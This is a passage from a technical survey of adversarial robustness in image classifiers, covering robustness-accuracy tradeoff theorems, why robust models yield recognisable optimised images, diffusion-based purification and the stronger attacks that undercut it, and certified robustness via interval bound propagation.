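The theorem also counts all possible images, almost none of which are photographs. If a classifier assigned 10^7,000 images to "frog", the robust 1% could still include up to 10^6,998 images, enough to cover every frog photograph anyone could take. Dai and Gifford point out that the theorem applies equally to a person who labels images on a screen and leaves static unlabelled. The theorem therefore can't explain why small perturbations fool networks more easily than people.

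Results that assume a distribution for real images are more relevant. Suppose a generator makes every image from a vector of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier makes errors on 1% of the images, then at least half of the vectors lie within a distance of 2.33 of one that produces an error, which is short compared with a typical vector's length of 55. This follows from a theorem that, for normal distributions and a given error rate, errors are hardest to reach when they fill one side of a flat boundary.

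Lowering the error rate to one in a million increases the distance only to 4.75. Accuracy and robustness improve together here, but robustness improves very slowly. How far the pixels move depends on the generator, so deriving a limit for photographs requires knowing how smooth a realistic generator is.

### A limit on the sacrifice

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a limit on how large this tradeoff can be. For a problem with two classes, they measure how far the boundary of the most accurate classifier can be from the boundary of the classifier with the fewest errors under attack. They allow classifiers of any complexity.

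In one dimension, the calculation is short. Suppose the two classes are equally common at the point 0. To the right of it, the first class becomes rarer at a rate of 3 per unit and the second becomes more common at a rate of 1. The most accurate classifier switches its answer at 0. Under attack with a budget of ε, a boundary at t causes errors on the first class from t − ε upwards and on the second class up to t + ε. The fewest errors occur where the first class at t − ε is as common as the second at t + ε:

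−3(t − ε) = t + ε, so t = ε/2

Halving the budget ε also halves the distance between the two boundaries. Morris and colleagues prove that, in any number of dimensions, this distance is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. They assume that the balance between the classes changes at a steady rate across the boundary.

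This is consistent with the example by Tsipras and colleagues, where the strong feature takes only two values and the budget is large enough to reverse the weak features. Morris and colleagues describe that example as a result about linear classifiers, but the argument with the two indistinguishable groups holds for any classifier. Their own theorem is most informative when the budget is very small.

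The new limit is too loose to resolve the question for images of realistic size. For smooth boundaries, its constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. On CIFAR-10, multiplying the 3,072 dimensions by a perturbation size of 8/255 gives about 96, while no two images are more than 1 apart in L∞ distance. The limit therefore gives no information unless the rest of the constant, which depends on the classes, is below about 0.01. The version for finite training sets needs at least (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images.

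## Why images optimised on robust models look like the target class

When an optimiser changes an image to raise the score of one class, the result depends on the classifier and on how far the pixels may move:

| Classifier | Limit on the change | What the image looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Small, such as 8/255 per value | The source class |
| Standard | None, starting from grey or noise | Nothing recognisable |
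| Robust | Large, such as an L2 distance of 40 on ImageNet | The target class |

The last two rows can't be compared cleanly because fooling images do not start from a photograph. Tsipras and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by running PGD from the same photographs, with the same large budget, on standard and robust models. The results looked like noisy versions of the originals on standard models, but many looked like pictures of another class on robust models.

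The budgets for these pictures were far larger than those used in training. The last column gives the change per value, in brightness steps, if the attack spreads the budget evenly.

| Dataset | L2 budget in training | L2 budget for the pictures | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 22 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 26 |

Restricted ImageNet groups many of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect".

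Tsipras and colleagues also displayed the input gradients. On standard models these looked like noise, but on robust models they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Researchers call gradients that do this perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in classifiers made robust by random noise, so they are not specific to adversarial training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that this made them considerably more robust. Alignment is not a reliable sign of robustness, though, since Ensemble Everything Everywhere produced changes that resembled the target class and still lost most of its reported robustness under adaptive attacks.

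### Generating pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to generate images. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 design with PGD, using L2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. To make a picture of a given class, they did the following:

1. Fit a normal distribution to the class's training images, and draw a random starting image from it.
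2. Take 60 PGD steps that lower the loss for that class, staying within an L2 distance of 30 (CIFAR-10) or 40 (ImageNet) of the start.

They compared the results with those of BigGAN, a network built to generate images. The Inception Score rises when a separate classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images cover many classes.

| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
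|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The ImageNet score overstates the quality of the classifier's images because, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, the images are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer to other networks, including the one that computes the score. BigGAN did far better on FID, at 7.4 against the classifier's 36.0 (lower is better). The result is still remarkable for a classifier that was only 45% accurate on ImageNet.

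The starting image supplies some of the colour and layout, because it comes from the statistics of the target class. But the method does not depend on such a start, since it also turned hand-drawn sketches of animals into fairly realistic pictures.

The optimised images show whatever cues the classifier has learned, including poor ones. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier against L∞ perturbations to tell horses from zebras. It seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and optimising a zebra picture for "horse" did not produce a plausible horse.

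### Matching a network's internal signals

A network's last layer computes the class scores from a list of internal signals, called the representation. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two photographs and changed the first until its representation matched that of the second.

When a photograph was altered until its representation nearly matched that of a completely different one, its appearance hardly changed on a standard model, but on a robust model it came to look like the second photograph. The robust model gave the same result when the optimisation started from noise, and when the second photograph belonged to a class missing from the training data.

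They then limited how far the first photograph's pixels could move. The standard model's representation of the photograph came close to the target under a small limit, but the robust model's came close only when the limit was much larger than the L2 budget of 3 used in training.

In the main experiment, the limit was an L2 distance of 1,000. Two images of 224×224 pixels can be at most √150,528, or 388, apart, so there was effectively no limit. Engstrom and colleagues used the same setting to maximise single entries of the representation, without the smoothing or jitter that standard models need. On the robust model, maximising a given entry produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes, from many different starting images. A limit on pixel changes therefore doesn't explain why these images are recognisable.

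Robustness alone does not obviously explain why these images look like the target class. It guarantees that any change that alters the classifier's prediction is larger than the pixel limit, but a large change could still look like random noise. There are three main explanations.

### Features that predict the label but are invisible to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if the correlation holds under the worst allowed perturbation. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust, like the thousands of weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label. If non-robust features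 are the easiest to change, an attacker's perturbation will consist mostly of patterns that mean nothing to people.

The first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues started from another training image, chosen at random, and changed it until a robust model's representation matched that of the original. They gave the result the original's label. Features that the robust model ignored came from the random starting image, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard model's representation. New networks trained on these images gave the following results on the ordinary test set:

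| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with standard model | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with robust model | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Originals | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training on the right images gives a model some robustness, which suggests that vulnerability to adversarial examples comes partly from the training data. However, the resulting model was much less robust than the adversarially trained model that the method needs as a starting point.

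In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that appeared to have the wrong labels. They used a standard model to perturb each photograph towards a target class, within an L2 distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, and labelled the result as that class. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

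| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the network gave the correct answer 43.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. In CIFAR-10 the next class after "frog" is "horse", so every visible frog in the training set had the label "horse". A network that learned from what people can see would call every frog in the test set a horse. To answer "frog", the actual network had to rely on the faint patterns that the attack had added to pictures of dogs, the class before "frog".

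### Replies to the experiments

Several researchers responded in the online journal *Distill* in 2019, and Ilyas and colleagues summarise the discussion. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation towards "frog" may also move robust features very slightly towards "frog". With random labels, a network can gain a little accuracy from this effect. This is a weaker objection to the result with shifted labels, because there the robust features point strongly to the wrong class.

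Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks. Training on them with their target labels did not produce a good classifier, so these perturbations contained no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and argue that the result supports their account of transfer, in which a perturbation fools a second network because both networks learned the same fragile features. In their own test of five network designs, those that learned most from the shifted-label images were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

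Goh also noted that the formal definition allows a non-robust feature to have no information of its own and to be only a mixture of a robust feature and a useless one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks trained on such features could not have done well in the second experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, which counts a feature as useful only if it helps across different kinds of training, and argues that non-robust features do not meet it.

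### A calculation with two numbers

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes of normally distributed data, a case simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, which average 1 and 0.1 in the source class and −1 and −0.1 in the target class. Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.05. The first number alone identifies the class 84% of the time and the second alone 98%, even though the second number's average differs by only 0.2 between the classes.

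The best standard classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). This gives weights of 1 and 40, so the gradient points almost entirely along the second number. In this model, robust training replaces each variance σ² with a larger one:

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

Here 1/λ grows with the budget. If it is 1, the variances become 2.62 and 1.05, and the weights become 0.38 and 0.10. The following table shows what happens when an attacker starts from the source average, (1, 0.1), and follows the gradient towards the target class:

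| Classifier | Distance moved | Result | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.13 | (1.00, −0.03) | Source, 0.13 away |
| Standard | 2 | (0.95, −1.90) | Source, 2.0 away |
| Robust | 2 | (−0.94, −0.38) | Target, 0.29 away |

These rows reproduce the three cases at the start of this section. The short move changes the standard classifier's answer. The long move pushes the second number far outside its normal range but hardly changes the first, so the result resembles neither class. On the robust classifier, a move of the same length ends close to the target average. The robust classifier's clean accuracy is 84.7%, compared with 98.7% for the standard one.

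The calculation explains the direction of the gradient but not where a search ends. If the attacker moved a distance of 10, following even the robust classifier's gradient would lead to a point far from both classes. In a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, the gradient can change direction along the path, and the formula does not explain why images from robust networks stayed recognisable when there was effectively no limit on how far pixels could move.

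### Features stored in overlapping directions

In the superposition account, the weakness comes from the overlap between features in a network that represents more of them than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of internal signals, and features overlap when their directions are not at right angles. The value that the network reads for feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j)

where a_j is the feature's true strength, v_j is its direction, and the sum runs over all other features. Ordinary images activate only a few features at a time, which keeps the sum small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target's value. The resulting perturbation looks like noise because it consists of many small, unrelated changes.

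*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first showed a connection between superposition, in which a network's features overlap, and adversarial vulnerability. It studied small networks and made only tentative claims about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis argue that it may be the main cause. If robust training reduces the overlap, the optimiser can no longer use it to raise the target class's score and has to activate features that belong to that class.

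Gorton and Lewis tested ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's signals as a combination of a few features from a long list. These reconstructed the signals of robust models more accurately, as expected if the features overlap less. They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. An ordinary image activated 126 on average, a single-step adversarial example 128 and a PGD example 351. The PGD result fits the account well, but the single-step result shows that an attack need not activate many more features there.

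Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for a toy network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer. Each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could check that an attack had not changed it. To move the answer from class j to class k, the attacker should change the evidence for class i in proportion to

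w_i · (w_k − w_j)

where w_i is the direction of class i. PGD found almost the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the formula, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

This agreement is to be expected, because the toy network is linear and PGD would find the best direction in any linear network. The inputs that the attack changes are more informative. Because the directions overlap, the attack alters evidence for other classes as well as for classes j and k, which it would not do if the directions were all at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues report the same structure in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and other image datasets, though most of these transformers had a narrow layer added to force overlap.

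### Changes that lead away from real images

Real photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. Some changes to a photograph, such as turning a frog's head, stay within that part, while others, such as adding static, lead out of it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that gradients look meaningful when a classifier is much less sensitive to changes that lead out of it than to changes that stay within it. The gradient of such a classifier has only a small component pointing away from real images, so an optimiser that follows it adds little static.

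Researchers compared each model's input gradients with the direction in which an image becomes more probable among real images. The similarity rose as models became more robust, peaked at an intermediate level, and then fell. This happened with three different ways of training for robustness. On a version of ImageNet with 64×64 pixels, excessively robust models lost both accuracy and this similarity. More robustness therefore does not always give more recognisable images. If training allows pixels to move too far, the classifier also has to ignore changes that distinguish real classes.

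### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations make different predictions, but they overlap. In the calculation above, for example, the second number is a non-robust feature, and changing it by more than about 0.2 also moves the input away from real data.

If non-robust features in the data cause adversarial examples, the perturbations should contain information that a new network of any design can learn. The shifted-label experiment confirms this prediction, which neither of the other accounts clearly makes. Gorton and Lewis can explain the result by saying that the perturbations activate combinations of useful features, but they offered this explanation after the result was known.

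Superposition predicts that vulnerability depends on how many features a network packs into its layers, even when the data stay the same. So far, the evidence for this comes from toy networks. Superposition also suggests that a perturbation can exploit an arrangement of features specific to one network, which would explain Nakkiran's examples. Huang and colleagues found that generated images and diffusion features both made robust classifiers' features easier to separate. However, networks used fewer dimensions with generated images and used their dimensions more fully with diffusion features, so robust networks do not all arrange their features in the same way.

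The account based on real images predicts the peak at intermediate robustness, which the other two do not obviously imply. It does less to explain why standard training makes networks sensitive to static. The evidence for non-robust features is the strongest for real image classifiers, but it does not rule out the other causes.

### Whether recognisable images mean human-like vision

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust classifiers divide images into classes much as people do. They used four such ImageNet models: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. The models' accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 photographs.

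Reznik and colleagues looked for images to which two of these classifiers confidently assigned different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust 130 numbers that control BigGAN, rather than changing pixels directly, so every image contained something like an object. They made three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, 1,008 in total. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten of them judging each image.

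| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A person and the majority of the others | 85.0–86.8% |
| A person and a classifier that the image targeted | 48.6–51.3% |
| A person and one of the four classifiers, on images targeting two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| A person and one of 17 further robust classifiers | 60.7–73.2% |

The second row is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems. The two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers, so a person always agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over all four has to be about 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did. Even on images that all ten people put in the same class, agreement with the targeted classifiers was only 45.3% to 54.5%.

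The 17 further classifiers are better evidence, because they were not used to make the images. On average they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and agreement with people.

These images are deliberately hard, so the percentages do not describe ordinary photographs. The study also tested no standard models, so it does not rule out that robust training brings classifiers closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people usually agreed with a robust model over a standard one. When those experiments set two robust models against each other and changed the pixels directly, the images were often unrecognisable, so robust models can have fooling images too.

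The two sets of findings are compatible. A picture optimised for "lion" shows that the classifier has learned some features of lions that people recognise, but not that everything it labels "lion" looks like one. Adversarial training constrains the classifier's answers only within a small distance of the training images, and the BigGAN images were not restricted to that region.

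## Cleaning the image before classifying it

Adversarial purification tries to remove the perturbation from each image before classification. Unlike adversarial training, it can protect an existing standard model without retraining, and defenders don't have to decide in advance which norm an attacker will use.

### Simple transformations

The earliest cleaning steps were ordinary image operations, such as storing fewer grey levels, JPEG compression and blurring. These discard fine detail, and often much of the perturbation with it, but an attacker who expects the cleaning can choose changes that survive it.

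Suppose a defender rounds pixel values to 8 grey levels, each covering 32 brightness steps, and an attacker darkens every value by 8 steps. If the values are evenly spread, three quarters of them stay in the same level, so rounding removes the change. The other quarter fall to the next level, which is 32 steps darker, so the average change is still 8 steps.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that blurring and compression return an image close to the one they receive. An attacker can therefore use the simplest form of BPDA, which ignores the cleaning step when computing gradients. This works much less well against diffusion models, which considerably alter even a clean image.

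### Diffusion purification step by step

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can also try to remove a perturbation. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a method called DiffPure:

1. Mix the image x with random noise z, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that noise level, removing a little noise at each step.
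3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The number α depends on a noise setting t, which runs from 0 for no noise to 1 for pure noise. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t = 0.1, which makes α about 0.90 and takes 100 denoising steps. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps, while a perturbation of 8 brightness steps shrinks to 7.6.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images more alike, but the two can still be told apart. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 7.6 steps has a Euclidean length of about 420 steps, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 41. The perturbation remains in the noisy image, so the defence works only if the denoiser removes it.

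Too little noise leaves the perturbation in the denoised image, while too much hides details that the denoiser must then fill in, which may turn a frog into a different animal. In one of Nie and colleagues' tests, raising the noise setting t from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. The best setting also varied with the type of attack, which a defender may not know.

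### First results and better gradients

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had 70.64% robust accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra photographs. On ImageNet at 4/255, its robust accuracy ranged from 40.93% to 44.39% across three classifiers.

These figures depended on how the attack computed its gradients. Ordinary backpropagation through 100 denoising steps must store the network's internal signals for every step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the denoising path by solving a second equation backwards. This needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradients inaccurate.

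In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) approximated the cleaning process with fewer, larger denoising steps and backpropagated through those directly. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% when PGD used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used their gradients. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar 45.83% under an attack that computed the full gradient through all 100 steps of the cleaning process.

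Another purifier, GDMP, repeatedly pulls the image back towards the input to keep its content. Its robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. Without the pull, accuracy under that attack was 38.44%, so staying close to the input had also preserved the perturbation.

When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from their denoising steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this to mean that randomness strengthens the defence, but it could also have weakened the attack. Lee and Kim used their stronger attack to compare a random and a deterministic denoiser at the same noise level, and found a gap of less than 8 points, which disappeared with twice as many noise steps.

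### Averaging over a defence's randomness

Attacks on random purifiers need expectation over transformation, the method that defeated random resizing and padding by averaging gradients over many random runs. Averaging over N independent runs reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of √N, which is about 4.5 for 20 runs and 11 for 128.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) used up to 128 runs per step on CIFAR-10. They also found bugs in earlier attack code, including one where rounding made the program use slightly different noise levels to purify the image and to compute the gradient. They argue that accurate gradients let an attacker manipulate the denoiser, which is itself a neural network, into producing an image that the classifier mislabels.

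A possible drawback of averaging is that different runs may require conflicting changes to the image. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) therefore concentrates its attack on the more vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues report that this and other specialised attacks do worse than standard ones once the gradients are correct.

Randomness also affects how to count successes. Suppose an altered image causes an error in 30% of purifications:

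| Rule | Chance that the defence withstands the image |
|---|---|
| The attacker submits it once | 70% |
| The attacker submits it ten times and needs one error | 3% |
| The defender purifies 11 copies and takes a majority vote | 92% |

Testing one purification per image and averaging over hundreds of images estimates how often a single submission succeeds. Kassis and colleagues call this statistically invalid, which is too strong, but the average is a poor guide to how often a spammer will succeed if they can submit the same image repeatedly. When Kassis and colleagues purified each image several times and counted it as misclassified if any attempt produced an error, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

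Majority voting recovered some of the lost robustness. Kassis and colleagues then reduced its robust accuracy to about 0% with smooth perturbations that change many neighbouring pixels together. They limited these perturbations by a measure of perceived similarity instead of a pixel norm, so the result does not give robust accuracy at 8/255.

### Classifiers built from a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also classify images itself, if it was trained with class labels. In the method Huang and colleagues describe, the program adds noise to the image and then denoises it once for each class, giving the model that class as the label. It chooses the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. If the average squared error is 0.020 for "frog", 0.023 for "cat" and 0.031 for "truck", it chooses "frog".

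To change this answer, an attacker has to make the image easier to reconstruct as a cat than as a frog. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that such classifiers withstand attacks and that their mistakes resemble people's. But the method only compares classes, so it assigns one even to static.

The amount of computation grows with the number of classes. If the program averages over 100 random noise patterns, with one denoising pass per class for each pattern, an image takes 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet, while an ordinary classifier needs one. An attacker needs gradients through these passes at every step, so thorough testing also takes a lot of computation, and full tests on ImageNet have been impractical.

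### Purifiers from 2026

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation about eight times the range from black to white, which leaves almost nothing of the original visible. During denoising, *NADD* pulls the image towards a point a small random distance from the input, so most of what survives of the original must come through this pull.

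The pull has to stop before the last denoising steps. When it continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation, much as GDMP had. NADD also adds fresh noise during denoising. It purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds on an H100 processor, compared with 47 seconds for a purifier by Lee and Kim that cleans each image eight times.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10. For the purifiers, PGD averaged its gradients over 20 purifications.

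| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 87.5% | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 63.6% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.2% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% |

AutoAttack is the stronger of the two tests against the adversarially trained network, but it is much weaker than the other test against all three purifiers. Judged by each defence's lower score, NADD is the best purifier but still scores about four points below adversarial training.

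Nguyen, Ta and colleagues also report a record 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255. They say the comparison uses AutoAttack, but the scores they list for Lee and Kim's purifier and several adversarially trained networks match those that Lee and Kim obtained with PGD. The comparison may therefore mix two attacks. The record holds only among the fairly small networks they compared, since larger adversarially trained networks have reached 56.4% and 71.0%.

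Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, clean the image by repeated small corrections. Each round adds a little noise to one copy and more to another, then denoises both. The lightly noised copy keeps more detail, and the heavily noised one keeps less of the perturbation. The program moves the image towards

coarse + 1.5 × (fine − coarse)

If a pixel value is 0.50 in the coarse version and 0.60 in the fine one, the target is 0.65. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the basic version of the defence had 88.27% robust accuracy against PGD with an approximate gradient that treats the cleaning as one step. AutoAttack, with gradients through the whole cleaning process, lowered this to 71.09%.

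A version that also learns what perturbations look like was 86.91% accurate under the first attack and 87.50% under the second. That would be far above the 74.97% of the best adversarially trained classifier, but Wesego and Rooshenas ran the second attack on only 128 images, so the margin of error is about six points. The second, fuller attack lowered the basic version's accuracy by 17 points but did no better than the approximate first attack against this version, which is also suspicious. Independent attacks could show whether the gain is real.

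### Classifiers on frozen diffusion features

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to images, passed them through a frozen diffusion model and trained a small classifier on the activations from one layer, rather than on the cleaned images. This method takes little compute because it needs no adversarial training.

Their most robust CIFAR-10 classifier had 73% clean accuracy and 56% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 44.4% under APGD alone. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under APGD alone. The noise added to each image probably disrupted the test.

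Huang and colleagues report that averaging over the noise lowered a similar classifier's accuracy from 46.0% to 17.3%. When they held the noise fixed, a classifier on frozen features withstood small perturbations better than a standard model but still needed adversarial training to compete with robust ones. Yagoda and colleagues had themselves presented the method as one that takes little computation but is less robust than adversarial training.

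### Adding purification to adversarial training

Since purification needs no change to the classifier, a defender can put it in front of an adversarially trained one. Nie and colleagues found that this raised robust accuracy, but they used the adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim found the opposite with their stronger attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Adversarially trained classifier | No purification | 100 noise steps | 200 noise steps |
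|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.3% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 69.0% | 58.2% | 53.0% |

One likely reason is that the purifier gives the attacker a second network to exploit. Denoising can also turn a small perturbation into a change that exceeds the limit used in training the classifier.

Purification compares better with adversarial training when the attacker uses a different norm from the one used in that training. At an L2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure with a standard WideResNet-28-10 kept 79.5% accuracy in Lee and Kim's test. Huang and colleagues list 66.7% for a network of the same design trained only against L∞ perturbations. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network did better, with 63.4% against DiffPure's 46.8%. DiffPure's L2 advantage depends on the attacker getting only one try per image, and the two tests used different attacks.

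Nie and colleagues also tried attacks that slightly bend the image instead of changing pixel values independently. Against these, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a network trained against L∞ perturbations kept 4.8%. The adjoint gradients probably inflate DiffPure's figure, though the gap is large. For a known norm and budget, the evidence favours adversarial training without a purifier. Purification is more promising when the classifier can't be retrained or faces kinds of perturbation it wasn't trained on.

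## Proofs that no allowed change alters the answer

When AutoAttack finds no adversarial example for an image, a stronger attack may still find one. A certificate rules this out because it is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the classifier's answer for that image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate.

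Attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. For one small CIFAR-10 network designed to be provable, RobustBench lists 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255, so the true figure is known to within half a point. The bounds can be much further apart for other networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD that had 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. The proof software used in the paper could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds.

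A missing proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. Conversely, a classifier can be easy to certify without being robust. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the example of a linear classifier. A simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. They also point out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently calls a frog a truck, a certificate may prove that no allowed change will correct the mistake.

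### Interval bounds

The simplest proofs use interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each signal in the network could take. If an input with weight w can move by r in either direction, it can move the weighted sum by up to |w|·r, and these amounts add up across inputs. The method then applies the rectified linear unit to both ends of the interval.

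Take an image with only two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and a network with a single layer:

- frog score = 3x₁ + x₂ = 2.2
- cat score = x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.4

If each pixel value can change by ε, the frog score can change by 4ε and the cat score by 3ε.

| L∞ budget | Frog score | Cat score | Proof that the answer stays "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.80 to 2.60 | 1.10 to 1.70 | Yes, since 1.80 is above 1.70 |
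| 0.15 | 1.60 to 2.80 | 0.95 to 1.85 | No, the intervals overlap |

The answer can't change at a budget of 0.15 either. The frog score is lowest when both pixels are as dark as possible, and the cat score is highest when both are as bright as possible, so no single image can produce both scores. The gap between the scores is 2x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The intervals prove robustness only up to a budget of 0.114, while the true limit is 0.267.

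Computing the gap as one weighted sum before taking bounds fixes the problem here, but in a deeper network the same error occurs between layers. Suppose one layer computes the sum and the difference of two signals, and the next layer recovers the signals by adding and subtracting those results and halving them. If each signal can vary by 0.1, the sum and the difference can each vary by 0.2. Bounding the second layer as if these varied independently makes its outputs also appear to vary by 0.2. Ten such pairs of layers would make the intervals 1,024 times too wide, although the signals have not changed.

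Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that training can largely solve the problem of loose intervals. They computed the loss from the worst scores that the intervals allow, so the network learned weights that keep the intervals tight. Unlike adversarial training, this method lowers an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

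### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

Tighter methods track how signals depend on each other by giving each signal upper and lower bounds that are linear formulas in the pixel values, rather than two fixed numbers. Terms that cancel in the network then also cancel in the bounds. The only errors come from rectified linear units whose input could be either positive or negative. If the input can be anything from −1 to 2, a straight line from 0 at −1 to 2 at 2 bounds the output from above. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but this bound allows up to 0.67.

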